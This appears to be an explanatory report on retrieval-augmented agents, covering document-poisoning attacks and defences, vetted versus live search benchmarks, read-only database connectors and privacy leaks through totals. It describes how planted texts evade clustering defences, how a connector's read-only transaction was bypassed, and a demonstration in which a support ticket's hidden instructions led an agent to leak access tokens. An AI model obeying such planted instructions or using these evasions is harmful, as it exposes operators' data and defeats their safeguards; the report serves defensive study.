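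Chen and colleagues then designed an attack to evade such defences. Their program writes four of the five planted texts in different styles, gives each a different reason for believing the false answer, and limits how much wording any two of them share. The fifth text casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, without naming that answer, and reports that a later check supports the false one. The texts no longer form a tight cluster, and TrustRAG let 29% of the attacks through. The attacker succeeded 36% of the time with access to the internal workings of the search model, which is a realistic assumption when the operator uses a publicly available model.

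Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, improved the defence. GuardRAG retrieves ten texts instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into groups with similar meanings. It gives each group of at least three texts a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of texts + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

The program removes the highest-scoring group before the model sees the texts. The table compares these results on HotpotQA questions. The two defences cannot be ranked because the TrustRAG figures are averages over three small open models, while the GuardRAG figures are for one older model, Llama-2-13B.

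| Attack | What the attacker knows, besides the question | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Nothing about the system | TrustRAG | 90% | 2% |
| Divide and Doubt | The true answer | TrustRAG | 91% | 29% |
| Divide and Doubt | The true answer and the search model's internals | TrustRAG | 91% | 36% |
| PoisonedRAG | Nothing about the system | GuardRAG | 77% | 6% |
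| Attack tuned to GuardRAG | The search model's internals and the defence's reactions | GuardRAG | 77% | 23% |

Neither team tested its method against the other's, so nobody knows how GuardRAG would do against Divide and Doubt. By design, GuardRAG also never removes a group of fewer than three texts, so it could miss a smaller set of planted documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants only one document per question. The document states a falsehood and contains no instructions, so software that looks for prompt injection would find nothing.

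Defences that compare groups can also discard good evidence. When Jiao and colleagues added reworded copies of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG wrongly flagged many of them as an attack, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. This is a particular risk for a curated corpus, where good sources often agree. For example, recommendations of the same drug from five medical societies may look much like five texts written by one attacker.

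Defences that rely on the weight of evidence work poorly when the attacker supplies most of it. ReliabilityRAG, another defence from 2025, looks for a consistent set of texts and gives more weight to reliable ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG still succeeded against it more than 90% of the time when the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five.

Better models resist more of these attacks. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, with no defence in place, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B but on only 23% to 40% with GPT-4o. Neither Chen's team nor Jiao's tested a leading model released in 2026, so these success rates are probably too high for the best current systems. Prior knowledge may help too. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that attackers find it hard to override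 what a model has already learned about medicine. But a model's own knowledge helps least with recent or obscure facts, which are the main reason to give it a collection.

Each of these attacks starts with the attacker getting a text into the collection, so an operator who controls who can add documents avoids much of the problem.

### How much review can certify

Jiao and colleagues call it impractical to check every document in a large or constantly changing collection, and simple arithmetic supports this. At ten minutes per document, one person would need about 1,667 hours, or roughly a year of work, to check 10,000 documents. A hospital or law firm might well consider that worth paying for, but a million documents would take the same person about a century.

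An alternative is to read a random sample. Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 documents, which takes 500 hours, and finds nothing wrong. If 1 in 1,000 documents in the collection were bad, the chance of drawing 3,000 good ones would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of documents in a clean sample.

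That result is useful for ordinary faults, such as garbled text, documents on the wrong subject or missed retractions, but nearly useless against an attacker. In a collection of a million, a rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to 1,000 bad documents, and PoisonedRAG needed five to control the answer to a question. The sample covers 0.3% of the collection, so the reviewer has only about a 1.5% chance (1 − 0.997^5) of drawing even one of five planted documents. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 45% of the collection, which would take some 75,000 hours.

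Sampling works much better on a small collection. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a sample of 3,000 has an 83% chance of including at least one of the five planted documents. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every bad document in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them can claim only that fewer than about 2 in 1,000 documents are bad, and the chance of catching a planted document in the million-document collection falls to about 0.75%.

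The same 500 hours would probably be better spent reviewing documents the agent is likely to read. The reviewer could write the 600 questions that matter most to users, run each through the search tool and read the top five results, at most 3,000 documents in total. A text planted to answer one of those questions has to rank highly to work, so it should turn up. The reviewer doesn't need to guess the exact wording of the question the attacker had in mind, since the PoisonedRAG attack usually still worked when the question was reworded. This check doesn't cover questions that aren't on the list, so an operator who needs an error rate for the whole collection still has to take a random sample.

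Any certificate also goes out of date when the collection changes. Reviewing additions as they arrive is often practical even when reviewing the whole collection isn't. Twenty new documents a day take a little over three hours to review.

### Vetted and open sources in neurology

Keeping out bad documents should also make an agent more accurate when nobody is attacking it. In March 2025, Masanneck and colleagues tested this with 130 questions based on the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines, half asking for facts and half describing a patient. They tested OpenEvidence and three versions of Perplexity, a commercial AI search service. They ran each Perplexity version both with the open web and with only the Academy's site and its journals' site. They asked every question four times in each of the seven setups, which produced 3,640 answers. Two neurologists rated each answer as correct,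 inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system it came from, and a third settled disagreements.

| System | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two vetted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (basic) | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |
| OpenEvidence (own index of medical literature) | not applicable | 82%, from its own index |

Vetted sources helped all three versions, and the weakest gained most. For the basic version, citing at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, was associated with half the odds of a better rating. The strongest version showed no significant association, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor sources. In the two stronger versions, restricting sources mostly turned answers rated inaccurate into correct ones and hardly changed the share rated wrong. The restriction therefore probably protects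 against dangerous advice less than the table suggests.

The biggest difficulty is that the questions came from the same organisation as the permitted sites. Restricting the search therefore directed the system to where the answers were, which might account for much of the gain even if the rest of the web were perfectly reliable. Masanneck and colleagues reply that they paraphrased some of the questions, that no system came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader medical index.

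The OpenEvidence result seems to conflict with this. Its 82% is close to what the two stronger versions of Perplexity achieved on the open web, so a broad collection of vetted literature showed no clear advantage over open search in this experiment. OpenEvidence may use a weaker model, which would hide a benefit from its sources, but the company doesn't publish the details. The experiment is good evidence that an agent does better when it searches a small set of sites known to contain the answers, but weaker evidence that vetting improves accuracy in general. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would use the same questions but permit only European neurology guidelines.

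### The curator's errors and omissions

That proposed test is also relevant to an objection to curation itself, which is that people are likely to trust an answer from a vetted collection more than one from the open web, and to check it less. A mistake in the collection therefore has more authority than it would on a random website. If the curator has left out one side of a dispute, the agent may present the other as settled. For example, an agent restricted to American guidelines can't tell a doctor that European specialists recommend something else.

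Specialised research tools give some grounds for this worry. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. Each tool had five tasks per paper, such as giving an overview of its topic and stating whether the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 got all five tasks right for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers market for scientific work, did so for none. In its topic overviews, SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning eight times out of 15, compared with two for Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot.

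Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of the research tools use fixed databases that their operators don't regularly update from retraction records, though the study couldn't establish the cause. Among the general tools, Claude and Perplexity each included a retracted paper without a warning in six overviews, as often as the research tools ScienceOS and Consensus. The results show that a tool built for scientists may still include retracted papers, but not that a curated collection is worse than the open web.

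Defenders of curation can reply that open search is also curated. A search engine selects the few pages, out of billions, that an agent sees, and outsiders can't inspect how it ranks them. The operator of a curated corpus can publish the admission rule and the list of sources, and can correct an error for all users at once. On the open web, a false claim may remain on hundreds of sites after its original author has withdrawn it.

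This is a good answer to the problem of errors, if the operator actually does the maintenance. It is a weaker answer to omissions, because users can't report a missing document if they don't know it exists. An operator can reduce the problem by including rival authorities where experts disagree and by logging questions for which the search found nothing useful. The agent should also name the collection it searched, so that a doctor who learns that an answer rests only on American guidelines can look up the European ones.

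## How much an agent loses without live search

An agent limited to a stored collection can fail for three reasons where an agent on the live web would succeed. Suppose someone asks for the train fare from Leeds to York next Friday. The collection may have no page from the rail company. It may have only last year's fares, so the agent finds an outdated price. Or the company may show fares only after the customer enters a date in a form, which doesn't work on a stored page.

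These losses also have different remedies. An operator can add missing pages and recapture outdated ones, but a form needs a connection to the running site or the data behind it. A single score comparing stored and live search combines these losses, so readers need to know how the researchers ran the test to interpret it.

### Stored pages against live pages

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between the live web and stored pages. Its agents did 89 research tasks, such as finding the number of medical-device recalls of a certain class in the United States, or estimating the probability that a ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search. Each agent did every task twice on the live web and twice with RetroSearch, FutureSearch's system for searching stored pages. Scores run from 0 to 1, but Bosse and colleagues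 guess that even a perfect agent would get about 0.8, because some tasks are subjective and some scores are wrong.

| Model | Live web | Stored pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
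| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Bosse and colleagues conclude that agents using live search and agents using stored pages perform "comparably", meaning that the models rank in roughly the same order. That is enough for comparing models, but deciding whether to remove an agent's live search requires knowing how much performance drops. Nine of the eleven models scored lower on stored pages, and the average score fell from about 0.39 to 0.35, a loss of roughly 8%. With so few tasks, the change for any one model could easily be chance, but the overall pattern suggests a small real loss.

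Nearly all of that loss must come from coverage or random variation. Bosse and colleagues collected the results within two months, so the stored pages had little time to go out of date. The live agents could read pages but not click on anything, so they couldn't gain an advantage by using forms. RetroSearch keeps Google's ranking of results, so this experiment doesn't measure how much more an agent would lose with a private index, which lacks that ranking.

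Gaps in a collection can also raise an agent's score. Bosse and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to predict and store the pages that lead to the right answer, but much harder to predict all the pages that might mislead an agent. Stored pages always load, too, while live sites are sometimes down or block automated visitors. The true loss on messier tasks may therefore be larger than 8%.

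### A broad collection for exam questions

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to build a collection that would be useful for almost any academic subject. The collection, CompactDS, holds 639 million documents, or about 380 billion words. Part of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered this part for quality and educational value, which cut it from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They added books, textbooks, scholarly papers, mathematics, computer code, Wikipedia and discussion forums.

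Lyu and colleagues tested CompactDS on five sets of exam-style questions. For each question, the software searched once and gave the model the best passages. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.8% without documents and 53.1% with ten passages from CompactDS. The researchers had deleted paragraphs that closely resembled a test question, so the model was probably not just finding copies of the exam.

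Much of the gain on MMLU Pro came from a small part of the collection. In a simpler setup with three passages, the model scored 47.7% with all of CompactDS and 47.4% with only the educational texts, compared with 43.0% with a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. In the same setup, the mathematical texts alone did better than the whole collection on mathematics problems. A builder who knows the subject of the questions may therefore need far fewer documents than a general collection holds.

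Lyu and colleagues report that CompactDS matched or outperformed Google Search on all five sets. With a larger model, it also did at least as well on two sets as a more complicated system that searches the web repeatedly. These results are encouraging for study aids and reference tools, but exam questions mostly test settled knowledge. One of the sets, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions written to be hard for non-experts even with unrestricted web access. Live search can add little on questions like these, so an operator can't infer much from the results about questions on current prices, laws or events.

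### Learning to search without the live web

Developers may also want to keep an agent off the live web during training, because Nakano and colleagues worry that training could reinforce harmful actions. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn a good deal about searching from a stored collection.

Li and colleagues had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, research about 6,000 questions many times each in a collection of 15 million documents. The model could search the collection, open a document and find a phrase in it. This produced more than 97,000 records of complete searches, some with over 100 steps. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano, to imitate about 55,000 of the searches that ended in a correct answer.

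They tested the smaller model on four sets of questions. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to verify but very hard to find. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses 830 of those questions with a fixed collection of documents. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that take several steps, and xbench-DeepSearch also tests difficult web searches.

| Test | Search used in the test | Before training | After training |
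|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Stored collection | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| BrowseComp | Live | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| GAIA | Live | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The model improved on all three live tests although it had never searched the live web in training. It gained much more on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because that test used the same kind of search index as the training. Training offline also avoided commercial search fees, which Li and colleagues estimate would have been between $5,760 and $28,800 for the 5.76 million searches.

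The experiment had no second copy of the model trained in the same way but with live search, so nobody can tell whether live training would have produced a better agent.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, argue that it does. They tested eight agents on 1,176 questions from ten public sets, with four attempts at each question. All the agents started from versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

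| Agent | Search during training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Results invented by a language model | 18.8% |
| R1-Searcher | Stored copy of Wikipedia | 40.8% |
| Search-R1 | Stored copy of Wikipedia | 50.9% |
| DeepResearcher | Live web | 56.6% |
| ASearcher | Live web | 57.6% |
| Wan and colleagues' basic agent | Live web | 61.4% |
| WebSailor | Live web | 66.8% |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live web | 71.1% |

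Every agent in the live group outscored every agent in the other group, but the groups differed in more than live search. Separate teams built most of the agents, using different questions and training methods. Some teams started with the base version of Qwen and others with an instruction-tuned version. WebSailor trained on carefully constructed questions. DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps and Wan and colleagues' basic agent for 320. The agents without live search also trained on narrow material, since two saw only Wikipedia and the third saw no real documents. Their low scores may result from this poor coverage in training, which a bigger frozen collection could fix.

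These other choices can affect an agent's score considerably. Wan and colleagues' agent had live search throughout, but its score rose from 61.4% to 71.1% when they changed the reward, the learning algorithm and the selection of questions, and let it recover from its errors during the test. That gain of almost 10 points is larger than the gap of about 6 points between the best agent trained on stored pages and the weakest trained on live ones.

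Li and colleagues' results also suggest that offline training doesn't always produce a weak agent. Their model scored 26.3% on BrowseComp, while Wan and colleagues' best agent scored 6.2% on a sample of the same questions. But this comparison is no fairer than the others, because Li and colleagues' model is newer and about four times as large. To isolate the effect of the search source, a team would have to train one model twice, on the same questions and for the same number of steps, and change only where the search results come from.

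### Collections built around known questions

In several of these experiments, the builders knew the questions before they chose the documents. For each task in Deep Research Bench, a program prepared a collection for the agent by running related searches and storing the results, typically between 10,000 and 111,000 pages depending on the type of task.

Chen, Ma and colleagues went further with BrowseComp-Plus. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. The team dropped 124 questions for which o3 supplied no usable evidence, 137 for which some page could not be downloaded, and 175 that failed the human check. By design, the collection therefore contains everything needed to answer the remaining 830 questions, but the test no longer includes the third of the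 original questions whose evidence was hardest to collect.

To make sure their agent could find evidence during training, Li and colleagues also searched the live web for each question together with its correct answer and added about 10,000 of the resulting documents to the collection. An agent has to search without knowing the answer, so it might never have found some of those pages on the live web.

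These are reasonable ways to build a test or a training set, because if the evidence is missing from the collection, nobody can tell whether the agent searched badly or had nothing to find. But an agent that does as well on such a collection as on the live web may do much worse on questions that nobody foresaw, and a company's frozen snapshot has to serve questions its staff haven't asked yet. Of the collections described here, CompactDS has this problem least, since Lyu and colleagues chose broad types of source instead of pages for particular questions.

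Li and colleagues measured how much the 10,000 documents they had added mattered to training by generating new training searches from a collection without them. The documents had made up less than 0.1% of the total. The share of searches that turned up one of those documents fell from 29.5% to 1.7%. A model trained on the new searches scored 6.35% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 54.81% for the model trained with the documents.

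The test collection was complete in both cases and only the training material changed, so this score does not show how an agent performs when its own collection has gaps. The model did worse than before any training, when it scored 20.8%, possibly because the large model still answered 44% of the training questions correctly while hardly ever seeing the evidence. The smaller model may therefore have learned to search without making much use of what it found. The amount of training could also account for some of the drop. Li and colleagues ran this experiment with fewer searches per question, but 54.81% is also the score they give for their main model, which learned from the full set.

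They also found that agents on BrowseComp-Plus were right 87% of the time when they opened a document containing the answer and 8% of the time when they opened none. Part of that difference may arise because questions with easy-to-find documents are easier in other ways. Even so, on questions this hard, an agent whose collection lacks the right document would probably be right closer to 8% of the time.

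An agent may fail to find a document even when it is in the collection. BrowseComp-Plus has 100,195 documents. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) object that this is far smaller than the collections real agents search, so fewer similar pages can outrank the right one. They built a harder version with 232 questions and about 25.6 million documents from English Wikipedia. Their search method, which writes one careful query per question, found only 36% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results.

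The search software can make as much difference as the documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same document collection with two search programs. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.9% of the questions with an older program that matches words and 70.1% with a newer one that matches meanings. An operator whose agent does badly on a frozen snapshot should therefore try better search software before paying for more pages.

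### Recent facts and remembered answers

A model may also already know an answer, so it can respond correctly even when the relevant document is missing. This makes stored collections look better on old questions than they would on new ones. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5, with no search tool, correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts.

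*LiveBrowseComp* then gave models a search tool for the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but removed every document that supported a correct answer. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools and only 6.2% when searching the stripped collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

For an operator, this suggests that gaps in coverage can make an agent fail even on questions it would have answered from memory. But the test exaggerates the problem in two ways. The remaining collection was full of documents chosen because they looked relevant but didn't help, and few ordinary collections are that misleading. The instructions also differed. Without tools, the models were told to make their best guess, while with tools they were told to check credible sources and note their uncertainty. Some models with tools may have declined to answer when they found no support. The scoring counted that as a failure,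 though many users would prefer it to an unsupported guess.

The team wrote 335 new questions to test how well models search when they can't rely on memory. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the team built the test, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or a little-known film release. Reviewers discarded any question that could be answered from older pages. Without search, all the models scored below 2%. With live search, eleven models available in spring 2026 scored from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4).

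The same models had scored 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, so they lost 14 to 36 points on the new questions. Human searchers solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of LiveBrowseComp, which suggests that the new questions aren't harder to research. The models had probably answered some of the BrowseComp questions from memory.

Nobody ran these questions on a frozen snapshot. But each question needs a fact that a snapshot captured before the 90 days began would lack, so an agent using such a snapshot would probably score close to the 2% that models scored without search. The loss from outdated documents would then be roughly 26 to 41 points.

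That is close to a worst case, since every question in the set depends on something recent. An operator can scale it down by the share of their users' questions that need recent facts. If 10% of questions need facts newer than the snapshot, and an agent with live search would answer 40% of those correctly, then using the snapshot lowers overall accuracy by about 4 points (0.10 × 0.40). The share may be close to zero for a historian's assistant and may be more than half for a news desk.

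The calculation leaves out facts that have changed. When a fact is new, an old collection usually has nothing on it, so the agent has some chance of noticing the gap. But if a company has replaced its chief executive or a regulator has lowered the safe dose of a drug, the collection still gives a clear but wrong answer. LiveBrowseComp doesn't test this because it excludes questions whose answers might change while the test is in use, such as those about league standings. Showing the agent each page's capture date should help, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

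### Forms, log-ins and other live functions

None of these studies measured what an agent loses when it cannot interact with a site. The live agents in Deep Research Bench and in Wan and colleagues' study only read pages, which both teams list as a limitation. Wan and colleagues note that their agents couldn't use search boxes within a site or personal accounts. A score showing that stored pages are nearly as good as live ones therefore doesn't cover booking systems, company registers that need a search form, or pages behind a log-in.

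A frozen snapshot can still offer tools for opening pages and finding text in them. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 43.9% when it could only search and read short extracts, 56.4% when it could also open documents, and 62.2% when it could also find phrases inside them. Leaving out these two tools therefore lowers accuracy without improving safety.

Other actions depend on how thoroughly the builder copied a site. Bosse and colleagues describe a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that had to add up figures spread over many pages. It noticed a pattern in the web addresses and requested the pages one by one. On a frozen snapshot, this works only if the builder stored every page in the series, including pages that never appeared in search results.

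### Measuring the loss on one's own tasks

An operator can't predict from published scores how much a particular agent will lose without live search, because the loss depends so much on what its users ask. The operator can measure it by testing the agent on real tasks, which takes some work but no special equipment.

1. Collect about 200 questions from recent users, and include the dull ones. Anyone who helps to choose documents for the collection should not see them.
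2. Have people answer each question on the live web and save the pages they relied on. Record whether each page is in the collection, whether the stored version still gives the right answer, and whether anyone had to fill in a form or log in.
3. Run the same agent on all the questions under each of the conditions in the table below. Keep the model, instructions and time limit the same, finish within a few days, and repeat each run at least three times.
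4. Count wrong answers separately from answers such as "not found". A system that admits its gaps may be acceptable where one that guesses is not.

| What the agent can use | What to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The collection as it stands | What the collection adds to memory |
| The collection plus the missing pages | The collection as it stands | Loss from gaps in coverage |
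| The same, with outdated pages replaced | The row above | Loss from outdated pages |
| Live search, reading only | The row above | Search quality, and pages nobody thought to save |
| Live search with forms and log-ins | The row above | Loss from having no interaction |

The two live conditions bring back the dangers the collection was meant to avoid, so both should run on a machine without private data, using test accounts that cannot buy or publish anything. An operator who can't do all these runs can do only two, one with the collection and one with live reading, and then use the notes from step 2 to sort the failures by cause.

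The result will be less exact than it looks. Suppose the live agent alone is right on 30 of the 200 questions and the offline agent alone is right on 14. The measured loss is 16 questions, or 8 points. The standard error of this loss is √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n), where b is the share of questions that only the live agent got right, c is the share that only the offline agent got right, and n is the number of questions. Here b is 0.15 and c is 0.07, so the standard error is about 3.3 points and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. With 89 questions and the same proportions, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points either way, and the test could not reliably show any loss.

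The operator should repeat the test with new questions as the collection ages, perhaps every three months. If the loss from outdated pages grows from 2 points to 6 between tests, and the margin of error is small enough to trust the change, the operator should capture the pages again. If a few sites with forms cause most of the loss, the operator could give the agent access to those sites alone and keep its other searches offline.

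## Giving an agent read-only access to a database

An agent can get current information from a database without using the live web. For example, a rail company can let an agent quote next Friday's fare by connecting it to the company's fares database. This usually takes a connector, a small program that passes the agent's queries to the database and returns the results. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to other software. The agent writes its queries in SQL, the usual language for databases, which can change records as well as read them.

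Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the records, but they may still be false, contain hostile text or be unsafe to reveal. For example, a customer may have typed a false address or a prompt injection into a form, and a payroll table is still confidential even if the agent can only read it.

### Five places to enforce the restriction

The weakest method is to tell the model not to change anything. This depends on the model obeying the operator even when a record it reads contains contrary instructions. Testers can try to persuade the model to make a change, but 300 failed attempts show only that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time.

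A filter on query text inspects each query and blocks those that look like changes. It works only if its developer has thought of every way to write a change. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, one connector checked whether a query started with SELECT, the command for reading, but a second command can follow the first. AWS (2026), in *CVE-2026-87911*, disclosed a worse failure in its own PostgreSQL connector. In the connector's default read-only mode, a crafted command hidden in material the agent was processing could run programs on the database server. This affected only customers who ran their own server and had given the connector an account with very broad rights.

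The connector can also start a read-only transaction, a group of commands that the database handles as one unit and during which it refuses most changes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the refused commands include those that create or remove tables and those that insert, update or delete records outside temporary tables. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *SET TRANSACTION*, this "does not prevent all writes to disk".

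Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL ran queries in a read-only transaction, but *MCP vulnerability case study* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) shows how to bypass that protection. The connector accepted several commands in one request. One command could end the read-only transaction, and the commands after it could then change or delete anything the account had the right to change. A chatbot user could have wiped the database by persuading the agent to pass on such a request. Another researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the connector's release. Anthropic fixed its code in May 2025 and retired the connector, but the downloadable package still had the flaw, and people were downloading it about 21,000 times a week that August. The fix was to send each query in a form that allows only one command and to open a new connection for each call.

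A database account without write rights is a much stronger safeguard, because the database refuses any change, however the query reached it. AWS says the strongest control is an account with only the necessary rights. For reading, it recommends an account that can only connect and read the parts of the database the agent needs. Such an account would have prevented the deletions through Anthropic's connector and the takeover through AWS's. Forkast, a trade news site, advises users of another connector, Postgres MCP Pro, to rely on a limited account rather than the connector's restricted mode.

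A limited account still has gaps. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could use Anthropic's connector to cut the query time limit to a millisecond, which would make other people's queries on the same connection fail without changing any records. Some stored functions also run with the rights of whoever created them, so a tester needs to check which functions the account can call. The account's limits don't control who can use the connector. Akamai, an internet security company, found flaws in three more database connectors in 2026, including missing checks on the caller's identity.

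The last option is a separate copy of the database. PostgreSQL can keep a standby, a second server that continually receives changes from the main one and answers only read queries. An agent connected to the standby has no direct way to write to the original. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, users of the standby cannot switch off the read-only restriction or create temporary tables. But if the main server fails, the standby can take over, and existing connections to it stay open and can start making changes. Extensions can also let a query on the standby write to another database. An operator should therefore give the agent a limited account on the copy as well.

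| Where the restriction is | What it depends on | How a tester can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model obeying every time | Only by estimating a failure rate from many attempts |
| Filter on query text | The filter's author foreseeing every form of write | Try many forms, including several commands in one request; passing doesn't rule out others |
| Read-only transaction | Nothing in the query being able to end the transaction | On a test database, try to end it and then write |
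| Account without write rights | The operator granting the right permissions | List the account's rights, then log in without the connector and try each kind of write |
| Separate copy | The copy staying a copy, with no link for writing elsewhere | Ask the server whether it is a standby, try a write, then repeat after a practice takeover |

The tester should bypass the connector when testing the account, because the connector may block a write that the database would allow.

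### The Supabase demonstration

Even a perfectly enforced read-only mode leaves the agent open to instructions in the records. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated in 2025 using the connector for Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a developer later asks the agent in the programming tool Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions, copies the contents of a private table of access tokens, and adds them to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

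This one connector gave the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private tables to read, records containing text written by customers, and a place to write where the attacker could see the result.

Supabase databases can have row-level security, a set of rules about which records each account may see. These rules didn't help here because the agent used an account exempt from them. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase (2025) objects that its connector does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The company also reports that no customer is known to have lost data this way.

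Read-only mode would have prevented the theft as demonstrated, because the agent couldn't have added the message to the ticket. But the agent could still have read the ticket, followed its instructions and fetched the tokens, which could then have appeared on the developer's screen or leaked through another tool, such as a browser. Willison therefore wanted Supabase to warn users much more clearly about read-only connections too.

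A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that a few weeks earlier the company had already begun recommending read-only mode in its instructions, wrapped query results in a warning not to follow commands found in the data, and written tests to check that the attack didn't work on weaker models. He reported that the demonstrated attack no longer worked after these changes. In September 2025, however, Supabase wrote that the warnings and its experiments with filters had reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and that prompt injection was still the main concern in read-only mode.

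Supabase has since told users not to connect agents to production data, the real records of a running business. If they must, it advises read-only mode, which runs every query through a PostgreSQL account without write rights. Users have to switch this mode on, because the connector can write by default.

The most useful change is to keep real data away from the agent, since a development database with invented customers has nothing worth stealing. That works for a developer building an application, but a support agent has to read real tickets. Its operator can instead keep access tokens and similar secrets in tables that the agent's account cannot read. In the demonstration, this would have protected the tokens even if the agent had followed every instruction in the ticket.

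### Working out private facts from permitted totals

Hiding private records isn't always enough, because totals can reveal them. Suppose a company lets staff ask an agent for salary totals but not for anybody's salary. It also refuses any total covering fewer than ten people. The finance department has 12 employees, and only one of them, Dana, joined after January. Someone asks for two totals:

- everyone in finance: £612,000;
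- everyone in finance who joined before February: £554,000.

Both groups are large enough, so the agent answers both questions. The difference, £58,000, is Dana's salary.

This method is called differencing. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language models that answer questions from databases, lists it among attacks, along with the related method of shifting a boundary, such as a joining date, and comparing the results. No query has to contain anything suspicious. The agent may even do the subtraction itself to give a helpful answer.

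In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tested attacks on fixed sets of statistics from a US Census dataset. They concluded that totals and counts alone don't protect individuals, even when an organisation releases relatively few of them. An agent that can choose its own queries gives an attacker much more information than a fixed set does.

### What privacy protections cost

A row limit caps how many records a query can return. It slows down someone copying a whole table, though they may be able to fetch it in pieces. It doesn't protect Dana's salary, because a query for a total returns only one row. It can also make answers to legitimate questions incomplete if the agent needs a full list and doesn't notice that the database has cut it short.

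A view is a stored query that people can use as if it were a table. The company could define a view of its staff table without the salary column and let the agent read only the view. PostgreSQL checks access to the original table against the rights of the view's owner, so the agent's account needs no rights to that table. A connector from Microsoft (2026) similarly shows an agent only the tables, views and stored procedures its operator has listed, and can limit the fields by role. But without the salary column, the agent can't answer even harmless questions about salaries, such as the company-wide average.

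Views hide columns more reliably than rows. According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, a carefully written query can expose hidden rows before the database filters them out, unless the operator turns on the security barrier option. That option can make queries far slower, and query times may still reveal a little about the hidden rows.

A minimum group size blocks questions about small groups, including legitimate questions about a rare disease or a three-person office. Differencing defeats it, as Dana's case shows. The operator can also refuse any query that would isolate too few people when combined with earlier ones. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) notes that keeping track of earlier queries takes a lot of computing, and that several people can get around the limit by sharing their answers. One person running several agents could do the same, unless the operator tracks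 all the agents' queries together.

Adding random noise to each answer can prevent differencing. The best-developed version is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's presence can affect the answers. A number called ε sets the limit. Adding or removing one person may change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a total, a common method draws the noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with an average size of

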